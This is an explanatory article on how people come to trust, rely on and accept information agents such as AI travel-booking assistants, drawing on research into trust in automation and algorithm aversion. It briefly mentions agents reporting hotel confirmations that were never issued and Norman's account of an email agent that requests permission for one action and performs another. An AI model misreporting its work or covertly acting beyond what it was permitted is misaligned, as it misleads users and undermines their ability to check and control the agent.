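# What makes complex information agents trustworthy and widely accepted

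## What does it mean to trust an information agent?

An information agent is software that gathers, filters or acts on information on a person's behalf, with some autonomy. Examples include a program that sorts someone's mail by importance and an AI assistant that looks for a flight, compares fares and buys the ticket. Unlike a search engine or a booking form, an agent lets a person delegate a task instead of doing each step. Delegation saves work, but people may not discover the agent's mistakes until later, such as when they arrive at a hotel and learn that they have no booking. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have therefore asked since the 1990s when people trust such software, when they should, and whether they will use it at all. These are separate questions, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating them as one.

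### Booking a trip, in 1997 and in 2026

Designers have wanted agents for travel from the start, which makes it a convenient example to follow. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1997) described programs that would reserve hotel rooms, arrange transport and set up schedules without human intervention, and others that would choose a person's reading and answer their mail. He invented an advertisement in which "Helena, your friendly agent" offers to schedule a trip. The agents of the day were simpler than those their designers were planning, and Norman saw no good way to instruct agents. An agent might learn by watching its user, or the user might program it in a small language, but neither method seemed adequate for a job like ordering and paying, which depends on outside events the agent does not control.

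In 2026 a traveller can type a request in ordinary language, and Lola, an assistant backed by Booking.com, searches, compares and books within one chat, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026). Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, has put $100 million into a more ambitious agent called Vayo. With the traveller's permission, Vayo reads the mailbox, picks out hotel and flight confirmations, assembles an itinerary and fills in the gaps, according to *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. It then monitors prices, and if a lower one appears, the system or a member of staff can ask the supplier to change the rate.

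In November 2026 Vayo began to make bookings too. *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that it books through direct links to suppliers' systems or by operating a travel company's website as a person would, and that it sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay if the supplier refuses third-party bookings. An agent much like Helena therefore exists, but few people use it yet. Vayo is an invitation-only test in the United States, and as of August 2026 AI tools produced under 1% of booked room nights.

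### Trust, reliance and the terms around them

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. By this definition, someone who lets an information agent buy a non-refundable ticket is trusting it, because a mistake could lose them money, but asking it for the time while looking at a clock involves no trust.

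The main rival definition comes from research on organisations, where Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. This makes trust an intention. Lee and See preferred to define it as an attitude because, in a standard psychological account of action, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect this process. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will therefore record a traveller who was too busy to set up the agent as one who distrusted it.

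The two definitions are compatible. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) treats the willingness as depending on both the attitude and how well the person expects to do without the agent. Its example is a driver who sincerely says that the navigation system picks the best route in rush hour, but takes the usual road anyway. The statement expresses the driver's attitude, while the choice of road reflects the driver's willingness. From here on, "trust" means the attitude.

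The other terms are easier:

- **Trustworthiness** is whatever it is about the agent, and about the people who run it, that would justify trust. For a booking agent this includes accurate fares and a company that does not sell the contents of the mailbox.
- **Reliance** is what the person does, such as taking the agent's advice or letting it pay.
- **Acceptance** is willingness to use an agent, or to approve of its use in society.
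- **Calibration** is the match between how far people trust an agent and how far it deserves trust.

When trust is poorly calibrated, people may trust an agent too much and follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance), or trust it too little and reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and finally aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it distinguishes between better and worse systems, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments. A traveller with high specificity might let an agent search for trains but never let it handle a refund.

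Perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision, and Wisniewski and colleagues criticise definitions of appropriate trust that require only calibration. Suppose a traveller judges correctly that an agent finds a decent fare about half the time, but badly underrates their own skill at finding one. That traveller will delegate a booking they should have made themselves. Better information about the agent would not correct this mistake, because it concerns the alternative to using the agent.

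### How the terms come apart

Travellers' trust in a booking agent doesn't always match its trustworthiness. A traveller might trust an agent because it chats fluently, even though it reports a confirmation that the hotel never issued. 24matins lists booking errors and inaccurate confirmations among the known limits of these agents. Another traveller might keep booking by hand despite having an excellent agent, because a different one once lost their luggage allowance.

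People often rely on an agent they do not trust when they have little choice. An employee whose firm books all travel through one agent may rely on it while expecting it to fail, and may not accept it either, in the sense of approving of the arrangement. Conversely, a person may approve of such agents for busy people but never use one. Trust can also be perfectly calibrated when an agent is not very trustworthy. For example, a traveller who knows that an agent often gets dates wrong, and so checks every date, has judged it correctly.

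A user may trust an information agent and still be unable to rely on it, because acceptance depends partly on the businesses the agent has to deal with. *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 United barred unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking flights for travellers because it says they pose security risks and could violate federal rules. A United customer who trusts such an agent completely still has to book without it.

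Because of these distinctions, evidence from companies needs careful reading. 商傳媒 reported that Booking Holdings' chief executive, Glenn Fogel, told investors that most of Vayo's testers let it read their full mailbox history. This shows reliance among people who agreed to test a product whose main function needs the mailbox. It is weak evidence of their attitude, and weaker still of the attitude of people outside the test. According to Booking.com's own headline figures, given in トラベルボイス's *ブッキング・ドットコム本社でAI戦略を聞いてきた* (2026), 89% of travellers are interested in using AI, but 6% fully trust it.

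### Norman's two requirements

Norman thought that people would accept agents only if designers met a technical requirement and a social one. Designers must build a computational structure that guarantees everything is under control, and they must reassure the user that everything is going to plan. He considered both hard and said that nobody yet knew how to provide the reassurance.

Norman wanted to reassure users by giving them an accurate "conceptual model" of what the agent does and can do, not just a soothing message. With this model, they could find out which actions the agent had taken for them, trace the sequence and undo any they did not want. They could also count on the agent to keep private matters private and to ask before doing anything expensive. For a booking agent, this means a readable log, a spending limit and a working cancel button.

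Norman's list of concerns follows from this. It begins with the feeling of control, since people are uneasy when a machine rearranges their affairs in ways they cannot follow. His next concern is expectations. A human face and a pleasant voice lead people to assume human understanding, so Helena's portrait raises expectations that the software may not meet. Norman did not think a human appearance immoral so long as it deceived nobody, but he advised designers to let users do without it. He also asked for safeguards against runaway computation, protection of privacy, and a way of hiding complexity while still revealing the underlying operations. A traveller does not want to read every query to every airline, but needs to be able to when a charge looks wrong.

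Norman thought that how much an agent should report depends on how comfortable its user already is. He expected people to want to know everything at first and later to find complete reports annoying. They would still want the reports available, much as people like to be able to review their bank statements even though they seldom find an error. He wrote that confidence comes slowly, and that automation's record justified the existing lack of confidence in it.

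The essay argues from a designer's experience, without an experiment, and its weak point is the link between the two requirements. A company can provide the reassurance without the guarantee. Users see the progress bar and cheerful summary, which cost far less to build than a system that cannot overspend, but they can't see whether that system exists.

### Two removes from the task

Users cannot easily tell the difference, because an agent puts them two steps away from the task. An airline's website already replaces the clerk at the counter with a screen, and a traveller who uses an agent no longer sees the screen either. The agent reads the fare rules, enters the passenger's name and pays. Unless the agent reports them, the traveller will not know about things they would have noticed while booking, such as a six-hour layover or an airport far outside the city.

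Anyone who delegates a booking therefore has to be confident of four things: that the agent understands the instructions, that it carries them out properly, that it protects private data, and that nobody has compromised it. Each can fail independently. An agent may take "near the centre" to mean the centre of the wrong town but make the booking correctly, or it may book the right room but leak the passport number. Norman once watched a demonstration of how an agent could be used against its recipient. It arrived inside an email, asked permission to search the recipient's address book, and returned the information to the sender. The demonstrators meant no harm, but he saw how easily such a program could request permission for one action and perform another.

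A live transaction in November 2026 shows how far engineering has come on these points. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that the travel-technology firm Travelport, the card network Mastercard and two partners had an agent find, book, pay for and ticket a flight. The traveller first approved the specific booking and price, and any further purchase needed new approval. A separate vault held the card details, so the agent never received the card number. Mastercard's system linked the approval to the transaction, and the payment would not go through if the two did not match.

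This is close to Norman's technical guarantee for one step of the task. It protects the card number and stops a faulty or compromised agent from charging for something the traveller did not approve. Understanding is harder to ensure, because the traveller can reject a wrong flight but cannot see a better one that the agent failed to find or that a compromised agent left out. The companies did not name the airline or give a date for commercial release.

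### Warranted trust

If users see so little, they may base their trust on almost anything. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) ask what causes trust. They start from the idea that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract may be explicit, like Vayo's promise to read mail without altering it or storing the original text, or it may be a tacit expectation. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, so the same agent can be trustworthy about prices and untrustworthy about privacy.

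Trust is then *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is an intervention:

1. Measure how much the user trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real capability, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

Trust in an information agent is warranted to the extent that it would fall if the agent got worse. Suppose a traveller trusts an agent because its interface is attractive. Good interfaces and good agents often go together, since a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not make the agent accurate. If someone secretly made the agent worse and left the interface alone, the traveller would trust it just as much. The traveller's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the agent happens to be excellent.

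This last case shows the difference between warranted and calibrated trust, though Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers use the terms interchangeably. The traveller with the superb agent trusts it to the right degree by luck, which causes no problem until the company substitutes a cheaper model behind the same screen. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

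Two kinds of evidence can help people base their trust in a system on whether it is trustworthy. They may follow its reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or they may judge it by its results, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Results are useful evidence only if the system was tested on tasks similar to those it will be used for. A thousand successful trials on domestic return flights, for example, are little evidence that an agent can plan a journey through four countries with a visa deadline.

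Explanations can help even when performance is mediocre. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern. If an explanation reveals that pattern, the user knows when to trust the classifier. For the same reason, a booking agent that succeeds on every flight but fails on every rail journey is more useful than one that fails equally often at random.

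*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses this scheme to build a table of warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust, but acknowledges that such a simple model misses much of how trust works among people. The test is also one for evaluators, because travellers cannot degrade the agent without knowing it and so cannot test themselves. Jacovi and colleagues describe research on detecting unwarranted trust as underdeveloped. They cite an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without good reason, so expertise does not reliably prevent unwarranted trust.

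### Why safety, trust and acceptance can conflict

An agent's safety depends on how it and its operator behave, trust depends on what the user has noticed, and acceptance also depends on convenience. A change that improves one can therefore damage another. Asking a traveller to approve every purchase catches errors, but it leaves them with some of the work they wanted to delegate. Turning off the requests makes the agent more pleasant to use, but its mistakes go further before anyone catches them. A good record adds to the problem, because someone who has seen 150 correct bookings has good reason to stop checking and will probably miss an error in the next one.

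Privacy involves a similar trade-off. Vayo can spot the missing hotel night because it reads the mailbox, but a thief would want the same access. A company that publishes its agent's error rate helps people judge how far to trust the agent, but may lose them, at least in the short run, to a competitor whose agent merely looks friendly. The parties also bear different risks. A traveller may happily accept the chance of a wrong booking to save an hour, while the airline, which has to deal with the disputed charge or the stolen account, refuses to let the agent in.

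## How does trust in an automated system form, break and recover?

A traveller opening a booking agent for the first time already trusts it to some degree, despite having no record to judge it by. The first few trips then raise or lower that trust. Engineers and psychologists studied this process in factories, cars and cockpits long before AI assistants existed. Much of the later work builds on the model in Lee and See's review, which begins with the information that trust is based on.

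### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort this information into three bases of trust. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record and its ability at the task. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. For a booking agent, twenty correct reservations are evidence about performance. If the agent takes fares directly from the airline rather than from a page saved last week, that is evidence about process. If it earns more commission from some hotels than from others, that is evidence about purpose, and learning of it may lower a traveller's trust even if every booking so far was correct.

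The three bases correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described as the grounds for trust between people. Benevolence is the hardest to apply to ordinary automation, which has no intentions towards its user. But Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that speak.

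People also infer one basis for trust from another. Someone who sees an agent perform well will guess that its methods are sound, and someone who understands its methods can guess how it will perform. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several bases than on one. A traveller who trusts an agent only because of a run of good bookings has no other reason to trust it after a bad one.

In close relationships between people, trust often starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found nearly the reverse with automation. Faith came first because their operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it work. When other researchers repeated the experiment with undergraduates, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee and See conclude that trust develops in no fixed order, from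 whatever information people have. For example, a new user of an automated travel agent has probably seen only an advertisement for it.

Chatbot users may divide trust into different parts than Lee and See do. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire from interviews and older trust scales, and surveyed people in China and the United States. They found four groups of answers in 1,546 responses and confirmed them in another 1,426: competence, benevolence together with integrity, affective trust (how people feel towards the system), and perceived risk. Competence is close to Lee and See's performance. Benevolence and integrity formed a single group, so the distinction between process and purpose may matter less to users than to engineers. Affective trust formed its own group, whereas Lee and See treat feeling as one of the ways people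 reach a judgement.

### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three such ways. In the *analytic* one, a person deliberately estimates how likely each outcome is and weighs the gains against the losses. Lee and See doubt that people do this often, since even experts seldom calculate when they decide.

The *analogical* route takes less effort. People put the agent into a category and trust it as they trust that category, much as they trust an engineer they have never met because they know engineers are trained and regulated. Reputation and gossip also work this way. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. This trust can collapse when the category stops applying. A traveller who trusts an agent because it comes from a large travel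 company may not know what to think when the agent passes them to an unfamiliar supplier for payment.

Lee and See consider the third route, *feeling*, the most influential. People become uneasy when something violates their expectations, often before they can say why. The evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy participants showed a skin response before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they lacked this response to losses and played much worse. The task involved no automation, so it is stronger evidence that feeling guides decisions in general than that it guides trust in machines.

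In Lee and See's model, feeling affects reasoning more than the reverse. For example, a traveller stranded by an agent's mistake may accept that the agent is right 95% of the time and still not want to use it.

### The loop between trust and use

How much people rely on automation depends on their trust in it, but also on their workload, self-confidence and lack of time. Lee and See also include perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation. When people rely on the automation, they see how it performs, which changes their trust in it.

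As a result, trust or distrust can reinforce itself. A person who trusts the automation uses it, sees it work and trusts it more, while a person who distrusts it does the job by hand and learns too little about it for the distrust to fade. Two operators who start with almost the same trust can therefore end up with one leaving everything on automatic and the other doing everything manually.

How easily people regain trust in automation depends on what it does. If it only gathers information, people can check it without relying on it. A traveller can compare the fares an agent suggests with fares they found themselves. If the automation acts, people can observe its performance only by letting it act, so a user who no longer lets an agent make bookings cannot see whether it now books correctly. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason operators' trust did not fully recover after the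 automation became more reliable. A partial solution for booking agents is to show doubtful users what the agent would have booked.

### What the user brings

People differ in how much they trust an automated system even before they first use it. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 studies from 101 papers and sorts the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and the user's state at the time, so a tired traveller rebooking a cancelled flight may trust an agent more or less than they would when planning a holiday at leisure. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system, which people can gain before first use, for example from a friend's recommendation, and then from experience.

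Lee and See's bases mostly describe the content of learned trust. A person's disposition to trust matters most at the start, when they have little else to go on, and it isn't the same as gullibility. In research on trust between people, those with a high propensity to trust were better at predicting who was trustworthy. Similarly, in a study of automation that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

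### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

The best-known experiments on how trust affects people's use of automation used a simulated pasteurisation plant. John Lee conducted them for his doctorate under Moray, and *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of them. Participants ran a plant with three automatic controllers and could leave each on automatic or take over by hand. Lee introduced faults and recorded which mode participants chose, while they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

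In the first experiment, both brief and continuous faults changed trust over several trials. The second examined what made people switch between automatic and manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller. In the third experiment, the model also held under different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. The fourth tracked which information operators looked at, and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

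A practical rule from this work is that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to take over when it does not. A person may therefore stop using an agent without trusting it any less, because they have become better at the task or think they have. In a study cited by Lee and See, a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be unjustified. In another study, participants were more confident in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

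In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found that trust was more closely related to delegation when participants knew their partner was a machine than when they believed it was a person. Some participants could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Delegation to the supposed operator also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared. One possible reason for the difference is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel that they alone must answer for what a machine does.

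Lee and Moray also found that trust has inertia, meaning that it adjusts gradually when performance changes. A first-order differential equation describes this adjustment. Its simplest form is dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is current trust, P is the level of trust that current performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. If performance drops and stays down, trust covers about 63% of the distance to its new level after one time constant and about 86% after two. Trust therefore recovers gradually after a fault is repaired. If the fault is permanent, trust declines until the operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

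A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

### A numerical model of trust

A simple calculation illustrates these dynamics for a booking agent. Suppose the agent has a fixed chance of getting each booking right, but the traveller does not know what it is. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* represents the traveller's belief about this chance. Each success adds one to *a* and each failure adds one to *b*. Trust is the mean of the distribution, *a*/(*a*+*b*).

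A newcomer might start at Beta(2,2), as if they had already seen two successes and two failures.

| What the traveller has seen | a | b | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 18 correct bookings | 20 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Then one failure, counted once | 20 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Then 10 more correct bookings | 30 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Or one failure, counted five times | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Then 50 more correct bookings | 70 | 7 | 0.91 |

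The weight of five is illustrative, not taken from an experiment. It represents the idea that people take a failure more seriously than a success, which has some support. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how far people trust it, and the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed a similar "asymmetry principle" for public trust.

Recovery is slow even when failures carry no extra weight. At a trust of 0.91, the traveller has ten units of success for every unit of failure, so each new unit of failure takes ten successes to offset. A traveller who makes four trips a year would need two and a half years to repair a failure that counted once, and twelve and a half to repair one that counted five times. Offsetting one unit of failure would take one success at a trust of 0.50 and 99 at 0.99. A good record therefore makes the immediate drop smaller but the full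 repair longer, even for someone who counts every booking equally, so slow recovery is not enough to show that people overreact to errors.

The rule about self-confidence makes the difference larger. Suppose the traveller thinks they would get 80% of bookings right themselves. If their trust in the agent falls to 0.87, they keep using it, because their trust is still higher than their self-confidence. If their trust falls to 0.74, they book by hand, so the agent never makes the fifty correct bookings that would restore it.

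The model is clearly wrong in some respects. It ignores order, so one failure and 18 successes produce the same trust whether the failure comes first or last. But in an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who first encountered an unreliable system trusted it less even after it improved. Old evidence also never fades in the Beta model, although it does in Lee and Moray's equation. And the model treats all failures alike, although operators minded unpredictable ones more. It is mainly useful as a benchmark for how much an error should matter to someone who learns only from the number of successes and failures.

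### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how errors affect people's willingness to use an algorithm. In the first study, 361 participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

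Participants who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. Four further studies, with 206, 354, 410 and 1,036 participants, varied the design. Two moved online and asked participants to forecast how US states ranked, and another had them choose between the model and a different participant. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, so people who rejected it gave up money on average.

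Someone who expects a model to be nearly perfect ought to trust it less after seeing errors, but that doesn't explain why people switched to the worse forecaster. One possible explanation is that they counted the model's errors more heavily than their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a participant expects the model to be right 95% of the time, represented by Beta(19,1), and expects to be right half the time themselves, represented by Beta(10,10). They then see 15 forecasts, of which the model gets six right and they get five right. Their trust in the model falls to 0.71 and their self-confidence to 0.43, so they should still choose the model. If they count each of the model's nine errors five times, their trust in it falls to 0.35 and they choose themselves.

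The reversal could also happen if people held such a firm opinion of their own ability that 15 forecasts hardly changed it. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was an anonymous stranger. But they may also have firm opinions about human judgement in general, and their choices alone can't distinguish the effect of those opinions from an extra penalty for machines. Dietvorst and colleagues favour the penalty, concluding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

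### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

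In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound from the truth. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from the algorithm and 30% when told it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

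The effect appeared again among 215 people who forecast the popularity of songs and 286 who predicted romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, most participants chose the algorithm. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms on numerical tasks and lower them after seeing mistakes. In the experiments on appreciation, nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake. Most of these experiments also compared the algorithm with another adviser. In an experiment with 403 people, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. This fits the rule about self-confidence, because people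 give too little weight to advice from anyone.

Expertise can also reduce reliance on algorithmic advice. In the last experiment, 70 national security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on it less than 301 lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The subject of the advice matters too. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people preferred friends to software for recommending books, films and jokes, where there is no correct answer. This suggests that people will initially trust an information agent more to compare fares than to choose a charming hotel.

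People do not always become averse to an automated system after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite an older study in which people still agreed more with an "expert system" than with a human after seeing the system make an error. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. An average preference for one or the other can therefore hide large groups on both sides.

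### Learning about one assistant across three tasks

These experiments mostly used an algorithm that did one job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people learn about an assistant that does several. In the experiment, 240 American adults worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks, and its accuracy was fixed for each: 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

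Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with the same Beta model. To find out how firm each person's initial belief was, they asked how it would change if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. They then calculated how far the belief should move after each real answer. People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would match the model exactly, and it was between 0.47 and 0.49 under other ways of estimating the initial belief.

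This counts against a general tendency to overreact. In the booking example, a failure after 18 successes should lower trust by about four points, from 0.91 to 0.87. If trust adjusted at half speed, it would fall only to about 0.89, whereas counting the failure five times would take it to 0.74. But the analysis fits one slope to successes and failures together, so it could hide a heavier response to failures. The AI's mistakes were also frequent and had little consequence for the participant, so the study did not test a rare and expensive failure after a long good record, which is the case that matters for a travel agent.

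The slow change in belief can also coexist with the sudden rejections that Dietvorst and colleagues observed, because someone whose trust is just above their self-confidence needs to lose only a little trust to change their choice. When Biswas and colleagues measured belief in the AI and self-confidence together, ten extra points of belief raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, and ten extra points of self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Lee and Moray's rule thus seems to hold for AI assistants as a tendency, without a sharp switch where trust equals self-confidence.

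Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because they think a person should start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since users have some reason to expect an assistant that is good at one thing to be good at another. The carry-over is still risky when the tasks differ as much as these did, because someone impressed by the assistant's answers about pictures would expect too much of its travel plans.

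In the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, a fault in one controller left trust in the others unchanged, probably because the operators could see that the controllers were separate. The user of an assistant deals with a single system for every task. A travel company that handles flight bookings, refunds and visa advice in a single chat may therefore lose flight bookings after a mistake about visas.

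The study also supports the dispositional layer of trust. Before seeing any answers in a task, participants estimated the AI's accuracy 8.4 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

### Repairing trust after an error

The simplest way to repair trust is for the system to work properly again. Trust in Lee and Moray's plant recovered after brief faults, and in two driving-simulator experiments it recovered after an automated car malfunctioned and then drove without error. All these participants kept observing the automation, whereas users who have left an agent do not see its improvements. The half-speed learning in Biswas and colleagues' study suggests that even users who stay will take some time to notice them.

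An explanation can help by making the error predictable. Lee and See report that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. In one of the simulator experiments, drivers who knew in advance how the car could malfunction showed no temporary loss of trust. In the Beta model, an explanation lets a user keep separate counts for different tasks. If a traveller with 18 successful flight bookings learns that the agent failed because it cannot read railway timetables, their trust in it can stay at 0.91 for flights while falling from 0.50 to 0.40 for trains. This helps only if the explanation is true. If the real cause also affects flights, the traveller will keep trusting the agent with bookings it is likely to get wrong.

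*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to trust when a second system catches a mistake before it does any harm. In a simulation, 157 participants planned their courses with a human adviser who either made no mistake or failed to notice an invalid choice. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

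The adviser's mistake was harmless, but it still reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to use them again. The AI that caught it gained no trust. The loss of trust was largest when the adviser worked alone and smallest when the AI monitored automatically, but these differences were not statistically significant. With only about 26 people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also measured trust after one meeting, so it can't show whether an adviser who keeps producing correct plans would regain trust. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Han and Ko on AI-assisted advice, in which trust fell sharply after an obvious error and later corrections partly restored it.

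For a booking agent, the result suggests that telling a traveller about a corrected mistake may reduce their trust even if they get the right room. This gives the company a motive to correct mistakes silently, which would protect the traveller's trust by hiding evidence they need to judge the agent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that letting people modify an imperfect algorithm's output, even slightly, can also keep them using it.

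An apology works differently from all of these. It adds nothing to the count of successes, and without an explanation it gives the user no information about how the error arose. It can help only by changing how the user feels or by persuading them that the company means well, so its value depends on which basis of trust the failure damaged. A wrong date is mainly a failure of performance, so correct dates afterwards are relevant evidence. A company that sells the contents of its customers' mailboxes damages trust in its purpose, and a hundred correct bookings afterwards would be little evidence that it had stopped. Lee and See cite research on organisations which found that formal rules and legalistic remedies failed to restore trust after a violation of fundamental values, and could reduce it further.

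## What makes an information agent worthy of trust?

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of a system and a person's perception of it. If a booking agent gets one date in fifty wrong, for example, testers can measure that error rate regardless of what users think of the agent. We can judge whether someone's trust is calibrated only by comparing it with the objective attribute, because their perception may be wrong.

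Mehrotra and colleagues cite the psychologist Bertram Malle, who listed five elements of trustworthiness: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. An information agent needs much the same qualities, but it also has to be secure because it may hold a person's mail and payment details. The AI ethics papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed concentrate on technical properties, probably partly because these are easier to measure than whether the agent serves its user.

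### Competence over long tasks

Competence, the ability to complete a task, is usually measured by accuracy, the share of test tasks completed correctly. The best models now answer most short questions correctly, but long tasks are harder. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best agent on its leaderboard, running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them. The agent's separate score of 77.4% seems to give credit for partly finished work, so it probably completed much of the task in many of its failed attempts.

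Arithmetic explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent independently gets each one right with probability *r*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Booking a two-week trip with several hotels could easily take 100 steps, counting every search, form field and comparison. An agent that gets 99% of them right would complete only about one such booking in three. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, it must make errors about a tenth as often.

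Real agents can do better than the table shows because they can correct mistakes. If an agent's checks catch nine errors in ten before they do damage, 99% reliability per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that always misreads one airline's calendar will ruin every trip with that airline, but its errors will ruin fewer trips overall than the same number scattered at random.

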